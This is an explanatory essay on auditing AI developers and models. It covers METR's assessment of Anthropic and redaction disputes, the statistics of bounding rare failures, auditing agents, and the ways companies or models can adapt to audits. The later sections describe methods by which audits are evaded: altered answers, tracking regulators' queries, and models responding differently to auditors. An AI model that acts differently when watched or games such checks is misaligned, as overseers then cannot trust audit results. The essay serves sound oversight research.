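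The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI evaluation organisations, has called for minimum conditions on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. METR's November assessment does better on some of these than others. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work, which seems reasonable.

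Access was less secure, because Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the assessment. The check would have covered how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But an evaluator would need this kind of information to verify many promises about safety, and readers have no assurance about it if the company can withdraw the check halfway through. A better agreement would fix the list of checks in advance and have the evaluator publish any that the company refused or withdrew.

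Maurice Chiodo and the technology law scholar Lilian Edwards have both raised worries about capture and redaction. Capture happens when an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the company it is supposed to check. It can happen without bribery, because people who spend months in an office make friends there, learn to see problems as their colleagues do, and may hope to work there one day. They also know that they could lose the chance to do further evaluations if they write a hostile report.

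METR's own account gives some support to this worry. METR says the pilot's design, including the decision to offer a silent exit, was affected by its need for good relationships with companies. It objected to redactions only when it thought they were fairly important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged, in the November assessment, that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

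METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. Its candour is reassuring, since an evaluator completely captured by the companies would have little reason to publish such a list. But disclosing the pressures doesn't remove them, and leaving out unflattering claims favours the companies even if each decision to do so was defensible.

Evaluators could avoid some of this by rotating between companies, agreeing not to take a job at one they have recently assessed, and having colleagues outside the building review their drafts. Newcomers need weeks to learn how a company works and whom to ask, so a six-person team could replace two people at a time to keep some of that knowledge. Who pays and appoints evaluators is a larger issue that depends on the audit regime.

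Embedding also won't help much if evaluators don't know what to look for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature. Most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them. Her argument fits open-ended risk audits well, but it is less persuasive for narrow promises, such as running a test before release, which an auditor can already check by comparing the date in the test log with the release date.

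### Redaction and what readers can check

The terms of publication determine how much of what an auditor learns reaches the people relying on the audit, and these terms have varied widely. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. A company with that power can block a conclusion it dislikes. In the 2026 pilot, the four companies could withhold their private information but couldn't block the report.

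In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

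Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In its October announcement, Anthropic said more broadly that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling AI responsibly, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

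The safety reasons for redaction are real. If the assessment explained in detail how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, competitors could copy the method, and the audit would have worsened the risk it was meant to assess. But Anthropic would want to keep such information from competitors even if there were no safety risk, so a reader can't tell whether a particular redaction was necessary for safety.

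Readers can check some conclusions more fully than others. The public can examine the benchmark trend behind the claim that the rate of progress has roughly doubled. METR's main analysis found an acceleration by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can therefore see that the central figure is uncertain, and roughly why.

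Readers are much less able to assess METR's forecast. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Ben Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. This may be the most important conclusion for anyone planning ahead, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material, so readers can only decide whether to trust METR's judgement.

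Even an accurate public summary can give the wrong impression if it leaves out a number. Brinsa describes an example from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who had seen the private report could notice the difference, which is a strong argument for letting auditors compare public claims with private evidence.

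Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other companies can learn which safety practices work, and scientists who don't profit from AI can offer their own interpretations. Readers can also judge how demanding an evaluator is, which is hard to do when a report contains only a verdict.

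She also recognises the limits. For METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the team published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Requiring full publication would be a poor rule for many audits, because it would give companies a reason to show auditors less. Brundage and colleagues' principle that access should be both deep and secure reflects the same difficulty.

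Designers can improve this trade-off by settling the rules for redaction before anyone knows the findings. For the weapons-testing audit, the agreement could let the company remove the test questions, which might help an attacker, but not the dates of the tests or the number of tests that staff skipped. The auditor would describe each redaction in general terms and mark the conclusions that depended on the redacted material. If an exact figure is too sensitive, the company could often publish a range. A range of 1.8 to 2.2 would have prevented most of the misunderstanding about the August report without revealing much about how Anthropic trains its models.

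A second expert could also read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Ordinary readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. The second expert should have no continuing relationship with the company, since otherwise they would face the same pressures as the auditor. A government could also take on this role. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the full METR report. Legislators have the power to act on the evidence, though they would need technical help to interpret it.

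Finally, redactions could expire. Information about how to train a better model loses much of its commercial value once competitors have moved past it, and at the current pace that might take only a year or so. Publishing it then would be too late to influence the decisions the audit was meant to inform, but it would let outsiders check whether the auditor had read the evidence correctly. A company that expected this would have to be more careful about what it called sensitive.

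## What a limited number of tests can show

Even an auditor who gets all the access they ask for has time for only a limited number of tests. Suppose an auditor randomly picks 300 of the fraud-related requests that users make to a chatbot, tries each one, and the chatbot refuses them all. The chatbot could still be helping with about 1% of such requests.

To see why, call the failure rate p. Each independent test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n tests come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

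p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this is 0.99%. The approximation p ≈ 3/n is accurate enough for most audits. It follows from ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication.

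| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |

If users made a million such requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. At that rate, an auditor who ran 300 tests would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests with no failures.

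The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the chatbot's failure rate were 1%, about 5% of such audits would still find no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's rate is below 1%. To calculate that chance, the auditor needs a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each rate was before the tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice when no failures have occurred. For 300 clean tests, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of 0.99%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.64%. Winkler and his colleagues recommend using any real information available, such as results from earlier versions of the chatbot. That seems right for an auditor's own judgement, but readers may not share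 the auditor's prior, so a report should also give the bound calculated without one.

A clean result is strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing a failure rate with half that rate. Suppose a reader thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. Seeing no failures in 300 tests is (0.99/0.995)^300 ≈ 0.22 times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so the odds of the higher rate fall from 1:1 to about 1:4.5. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is 0.86 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the reader should hardly change their mind.

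Kaur also assumes that an auditor could run at most 100,000 tests. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean results wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

### When tests resemble each other

The calculation assumes 300 independent tests, but auditors often write a few templates and vary the details. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 30 templates, with ten versions of each. If the chatbot refuses one version of a fake invoice request, it will probably refuse the other nine, so these add little information. The design effect measures how much is lost:

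design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 tests therefore give about as much information as 300/3.7 ≈ 81 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3/81 ≈ 3.7%.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, though the figure varies widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. The worst of the three cases is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that generates many questions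 from each of a set of industrial maintenance rules. Its correlation was about 0.9 and its design effect about 40.

An auditor with a clean result can't measure ρ from that audit, because every result is the same. They have to borrow a value from similar audits or use a graded score that varies between refusals. Plugging 81 into the rule of three gives a bound of about 3.7%, but this is an approximation, since the true bound depends on how failures are spread across templates. With ρ at 0.3, the bound is about 3.1% if most templates never fail and a few fail about a third of the time. It is about 2.3% if the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common way to model such variation, so the approximation is a little cautious here. For audits with some failures, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating the margin of error on small, clustered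 evaluations. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters was reliable at every sample size.

If writing templates takes little effort, 300 templates used once each are much better than 30 used ten times. Repeating an identical prompt has a different use, which is to learn how a model usually responds when its answers vary. A few repeats are enough for this. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and three responses raised this to 95%.

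A small number of tests is not enough to find responses a model rarely gives. These responses matter because someone who wants instructions for fraud, for example, can keep asking. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports how five small open models responded to 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single response to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

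Repeated scoring has a similar problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one AI model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because they share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. An auditor would probably learn more by checking how many known failures the scorer catches. If it catches 60%, the 300 clean scores support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1%/0.6 ≈ 1.7%.

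### When an agent can try again

An AI agent, which acts over many steps, may fail at a dangerous task and then try again. Full successes are rare, so testers often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of a clean result then depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

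Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one in 10% of attempts. It needs about 40 attempts on average to finish if it keeps its progress after a failure, but about 11,000 if every failure sends it back to the start.

Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt makes a large difference to what an audit can certify. Suppose the auditor runs ten tests at each of the four milestones and the agent fails all 40. The auditor wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the agent can save files, reuse stolen passwords or otherwise resume from where it stopped.

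The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is no higher than in the prepared test, whatever has happened earlier in the task. The audit doesn't test this assumption. Suppose 10% of company networks have a weakness that lets the agent pass both milestones of a two-step task, and the agent fails both on every other network. Separate tests on random networks would find a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying them would give a 1% chance of passing both. The real chance is 10%, because the same networks are vulnerable at both steps.

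### Uses outside the sample

The bound of 1% applies only to requests like those the auditor sampled. Suppose the sample represents 90% of the chatbot's uses, and the other 10% are in languages or settings that the auditor didn't try. The failure rate in the untested part could be anything up to 100%, so the bound for all uses is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

With 30,000 clean tests instead of 300, the figure would still be just over 10%. The auditor can reduce it only by testing the missing uses or arguing that they resemble the tested ones.

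Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will respond safely to all fraud requests just because it refused 300 from a benchmark. The test's construct validity also depends on whether the scorer counts the right responses as failures.

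A random sample of real conversations is the best starting point, if users' privacy can be protected. The auditor can divide the conversations by language, product and type of user, and test extra cases from small but risky groups. When combining the results, the auditor should weight each group by its share of real use, or the extra cases will distort the overall rate. A new product has no past conversations to sample, so the auditor has to state which uses the tests are meant to represent.

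### Choosing each query in light of the last

An auditor can sometimes learn more by choosing each query after seeing the previous answers. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a secret cutoff, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The auditor can find the cutoff in ten queries by asking each time about the middle of the remaining range. They can then calculate each group's approval rate from data on applicants' scores, without more queries.

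*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to more complicated models. The auditor wants to estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates to within ε. The auditor starts with a family of models that must include the lender's, and after each answer discards the models that would have answered differently. Each query is chosen so that even the least helpful answer leaves as few further queries as possible. When the largest and smallest differences among the remaining models are within 2ε of each other, the auditor reports the midpoint, which can be wrong by at most ε.

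Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², which is 10,000 for an error of one percentage point. Yan and Zhang studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. When the features follow a normal distribution in each group, the number of queries needed is roughly proportional to

min(d, 1/ε²)

where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features, adaptive queries could save the auditor a great deal of work. With 50,000, random sampling would be just as good. Yan and Zhang also prove that for flexible enough families of models, there are cases in which no method does much better than random sampling. Large language models are extremely flexible, so auditors shouldn't expect this technique to reduce 30,000 tests of a chatbot to a few hundred.

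The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear method, on data about reoffending and student performance. With 20 to 120 queries, at least one of the two adaptive methods generally had a lower average error than random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other. Finding the ideal sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so the practical version uses an approximation.

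The main danger is choosing the wrong family of models. If the lender also rejects everyone from one postcode, the ten queries about credit scores will reveal the cutoff but not the postcode rule. Random sampling might include people from that postcode, so an auditor who uses adaptive queries should keep some random ones to check that the model behaves as predicted.

A more recent method, from Ajarra and Basu's *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), avoids reconstructing the model. Each query compares people from different groups, and the auditor learns only which of them the model favoured. On the reoffending data, its error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both are far smaller than any difference an auditor would care about. More usefully, the auditor can also see where the disparities are largest, such as among people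 with several previous arrests. The method's guarantee still depends on the family of models, and for some families, choosing queries adaptively has no guaranteed advantage.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who monitors a hiring tool may want to check the results every week and raise the alarm as soon as there is clear evidence of bias. Ordinary significance tests are unsuited to this. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every check.

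Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the tool is unfair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. At each step the auditor looks at the tool's decisions on one random person from each group, Y₀ and Y₁, where 1 means approval and 0 means rejection. The gambler's wealth changes from K(t − 1) to

K(t) = K(t − 1) × (1 + λ(t) × (Y₀ − Y₁))

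The gambler must choose the bet λ(t) before seeing the decisions. If the tool approves both groups at the same rate, no strategy can make money on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the auditor waits until wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. They can look at the results as often as they like and stop when this happens.

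Suppose the gambler always bets 0.5. Wealth grows by half when the tool approves only the person from the first group, halves when it approves only the person from the second, and otherwise stays the same. After eight pairs that favour the first group and none that favour the second, wealth is 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, and the auditor can report unfairness. If one pair favoured the second group, the auditor would need ten that favour the first. The real method adjusts the bet as results come in, so it can detect bias in either direction.

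If the groups' approval rates differ by Δ, the average number of steps before an alarm is at most proportional to

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²))

Reducing a difference from 20 percentage points to 10 therefore makes this limit about five times as large. In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, betting usually found unfairness sooner than repeated fixed-size tests with a comparable rate of false alarms. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster, but only when they raised false alarms more than half the time.

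To show in the same way that the chatbot's failure rate is below 1%, the auditor could multiply the wealth by 0.999/0.99 after each refusal and by 0.1 after each failure. If the true rate were 1%, the average multiplier would be 1. With no failures, wealth reaches 20 after about 330 tests, compared with 299 for a fixed plan that requires a clean result. If the chatbot fails once, the auditor can't use the fixed plan to show that the rate is below 1%, but with betting, wealth can still recover and reach 20 after about 590 tests. This flexibility seems well worth the 30 or so extra tests needed when there are no failures.

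Similar tests are still a problem with betting. If the auditor bets separately on ten versions of the same fake invoice request, wealth can grow ten times faster than the evidence justifies, so the auditor should place one bet per template. The people in a fairness audit also have to be a random sample. Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for a biased sample if the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to be included, but the test then takes longer.

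If a test raises no alarm, that doesn't show the tool is fair, because the auditor may have stopped too early. If the auditor keeps testing, the basic test will eventually detect any persistent difference, however trivial. The auditor can instead set a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, but differences just above it then take a very long time to confirm.

Monitoring many groups at once raises the threshold. With 20 groups, the standard correction requires one group's wealth to reach 20/0.05 = 400. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies what happens when auditors combine the groups' wealth. If all 20 groups have a wealth of 1.2, none is near 400, but the product is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38, which is above the single-test threshold of 1/0.05 = 20. When only one group is affected, averaging works better than multiplying, because losses in the other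 groups cancel that group's gains in the product. Bharti and colleagues propose a test that balances the two, which is sensible when the auditor doesn't know how widespread a problem might be.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A refusal looks the same whether the chance of a harmful response was one in a hundred or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these underlying probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour in question.

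They measure this probability for each prompt in a small sample and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. They then extend the line to forecast the result for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

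As a simplified example of the extrapolation, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the exponent will be −2.67 at 10,000 prompts and −1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although a typical test of 1,000 prompts would show no failures.

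Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. An auditor could use such a forecast to decide whether a risk needs more investigation, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that a failure rate is below a precise limit.

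In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, this test correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

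The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Attackers who learn from their failures will break this assumption, and so will customers who find new uses for the model. The sample also has to be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Chance can tilt a line fitted to only ten points. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the approach to work at the scale of real deployments, with millions or billions of prompts, but they didn't test this.

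It also reduces the number of prompts needed more than the number of responses. An auditor who can't see the model's probabilities may have to sample 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and 100 responses are still too few to tell whether a prompt's probability of producing the behavior is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They alter the internal calculations of a copy of the model so that it produces harmful responses more often. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose 50 of the altered model's 500 responses are harmful, and each of these was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated probability of a harmful response from the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

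On tests of misuse and misalignment, sampling from an altered version of the model matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. But if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The auditor also needs access to the model's internals to use this method, which is one of the clearer practical reasons to negotiate for that access.

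### Letting AI write and run the tests

AI auditing agents can produce far more tests than people can. In Petri, an Anthropic tool, one model invents a scenario and simulates the user and software that the tested model interacts with, and another model scores the conversation. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Bloom as a complementary tool that examines particular misaligned behaviours in more depth.

A thousand generated scenarios rarely provide as much evidence as a thousand independent tests. They come from one model, which tends to repeat certain patterns, so they may resemble each other as much as versions of a template do. The agent is also designed to provoke failures. If it succeeds in 5% of conversations, it doesn't follow that 5% of users will see a failure, and if it never succeeds, the rule of three doesn't bound the failure rate among real users. An auditor who wants that rate still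 needs a random sample of real uses. The agent is more useful for finding kinds of failure to include in the next round of tests.

The scenarios can also be unrealistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that auditing agents have to build an environment from nothing, which can leave inconsistencies and clues that the scenario is a test. The paper instead continues from the transcript of a real coding session. This should make the scenario more believable, but public coding sessions may differ from the work that an AI company gives its internal agents. *ANCHOR* notes that existing auditing models may refuse to play a malicious user or may play one badly. The system under test then looks safer than it is.

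To interpret a clean result from an auditing agent, one needs to know how often the agent flags unsafe systems and how often it flags safe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a safe model, so a reader who thought the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe should lower this to 10%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, a clean result should leave the reader's estimate at 50%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the success rates that testers usually report.

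Researchers could estimate an auditing agent's detection rate and false-positive rate by running it on models with planted problems and on models without them. The models in *AuditBench* are a good start, but a detection rate measured on them may not hold for problems that arise by accident in training, because the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

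Auditors would also have to repeat the measurement whenever the agent changes. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* wanted to know whether the agents' attacks were up to date and how reliable their scoring was. If an agent finds 30 failures in March and 10 in June, the system may have improved, or the agent may have a new scorer or outdated attacks. Running the March version of the agent on the June system would help distinguish these explanations, if someone has kept the old version and its prompts.

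## When the company or the model can adapt to the audit

The bounds in the previous section assume that a system behaves the same way during an audit as it does in use. If it doesn't, a larger sample won't help. Suppose a chatbot refuses every fraud request from an auditor's account but helps with 5% of those from customers. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can put the failure rate below 0.01%. That bound is correct for the auditor's requests, but the rate for customers is still 5%, and more tests from the same account wouldn't reveal it.

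An auditor may see different behavior than customers do because the company gives the auditor a better system. This can also happen when the company is completely honest, if the model responds to signs of who is asking or whether it is being tested. The two cases need different remedies because a company can plan for an audit and make promises about it, while a model's response may be an accident of training that nobody at the company knows about.

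### A company that changes its system after the audit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to measure the gap between two groups' approval rates. They know which group each person belongs to and which family of models the company uses (decision trees, for example), but not which model in that family. The company answers truthfully during the audit. Afterwards it can switch to any other model in the family that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Those answers have to stay the same because the auditor could repeat the queries.

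The auditor therefore needs to know how much the gap could change without contradicting any recorded answer. Godinot and colleagues call the largest possible change the diameter. For a family flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, they prove that

diameter = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

The gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so the diameter is at most 2. An auditor who queries 10% of each group gets a diameter of 1.8, which rules out very little about the model the company will use next. The diameter depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on which ones. With a model this flexible, the auditor can't infer the decision on one applicant from the decision on another, so no choice of queries can beat random sampling.

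Real models are less flexible, so the team also tested 500 combinations of model type and settings on data about income, reoffending and exam results. The simulated auditor queried a random 10% of each dataset. On the larger datasets, linear models left the company little room to change the gap. More flexible models left more room, and on the income and exam data the diameter came close to its maximum.

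These are worst cases that the auditor's evidence can't rule out, not predictions of what companies are likely to do. A diameter of 1.8 allows for a lender that approves nearly everyone in one group and nearly nobody in the other, which would usually be very bad for profits. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a single round of queries. An auditor could spread the queries over a year on dates the company doesn't know. With deeper access, the auditor could also record a digital fingerprint of the model and check later that the company still uses it.

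### A company that gives the auditor different answers

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the company answers truthfully. In its setup, the company receives all the auditor's queries at once, knows who sent them, and can return any answers it likes. Customers still get the original model's decisions, which the auditor can't see.

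The auditor's only defence is prior knowledge, which the paper represents as the set of models an honest company might plausibly use for the task. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether a model from that set could have produced them.

If the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always pass both checks. At least one set of answers must be both fair and plausible, because otherwise the auditor would have known the company was unfair before asking anything. A company that knows the auditor's standard can find such a set and submit it. Even a large public dataset is therefore useless as prior knowledge in this setting.

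Private knowledge helps the auditor because the company has to guess how many disagreements its altered answers will create. Suppose an auditor has experts' private judgements of 1,000 job applicants, 500 from each of two groups. The company's tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other, so making the rates equal would require altering at least 0.2 × 500 = 100 answers. The tool's unaltered answers differ from the experts' judgements for 150 applicants, and the auditor tolerates up to 200 disagreements. If 80 of the altered answers create a disagreement and 20 remove one, the total rises to 210 and the auditor notices. A company that had seen the experts' judgements would know how close it was to the limit.

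Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the chance of detecting the manipulation, assuming that all plausible models are equally likely. That chance depends on the number of queries and on the ratio of two distances. The first is how far the auditor's own labels are from being fair, and the second is how far the company's answers may stray from those labels before the auditor objects. Detection is certain if the two distances are equal and impossible if the labels are perfectly fair, because the auditor then expects fair answers.

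The team's experiments used US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. Simulated companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero for the task of telling whether a celebrity was smiling, but not in the other three cases. Smiles are fairly easy for models to recognise, so the auditor can be strict about disagreements. Employment is harder to predict, so honest models make many errors, and altered answers are hard to tell apart from them. Hiring is probably more like the employment task, which would make hiring tools hard to audit this way.

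The method also assumes that an honest company's model always gives plausible answers. But if a company really removed the gap from its hiring tool, the tool's answers might differ from the experts' just as often as if the company had only altered them. An auditor should therefore treat implausible answers as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

### Hiding which answers count

A company can adapt to an audit more easily if it can see the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform appear to have fewer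 scam ads than it did.

The 2026 paper proposes hiding from the company which answers the auditor checks. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then looks up a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor read. The subset includes a few "canaries", cases whose real answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the public service. If the company has changed a canary's answer, the auditor can detect the change by comparing it with the real one.

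With 400 ordinary queries, split evenly between two groups, the company could hide one percentage point of unfairness by altering two answers. If the auditor has five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company is only about 2%. If the 400 queries are instead hidden among 2,000 cases, the company doesn't know which 400 the auditor will draw, so it has to alter extra answers as a safety margin. By the paper's formula, it would need about 220 alterations for a 95% chance of passing, which raises the chance of detection to about 37%.

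That figure is probably too optimistic. The proof shows that 220 alterations are enough for the company to pass, but it may need fewer. If both groups' approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation gives about 84, and the chance of detection falls to about 16%. The paper's estimate that its method often doubles the detection rate on real datasets relies on the same formula. Hiding the queries still seems worthwhile because it requires little of the auditor, but it works poorly for small groups. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

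Some companies may mislead auditors without altering any answers. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers developers who avoid outright lies because the penalties are severe, but train many models and present the one with the most convenient results. An auditor who retrained that model from the same code and data would find nothing wrong. The paper suggests that developers preregister how they will choose a model, so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether they followed the plan.

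### A model that responds to who is asking

These methods don't help when the company is honest but the model itself treats auditors differently. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, August 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on the user's apparent identity. The study compared 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The invented employees let the researchers separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of working at an AI company.

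Every identity got the same questions, about 100 for each task. The researchers put the user's email address, name and background where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would normally store them. These were the average differences between well-known AI people and ordinary users:

| What the researchers measured | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said | −1.4 percentage points |
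| Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Its grade for another answer, out of 10 | −0.11 |
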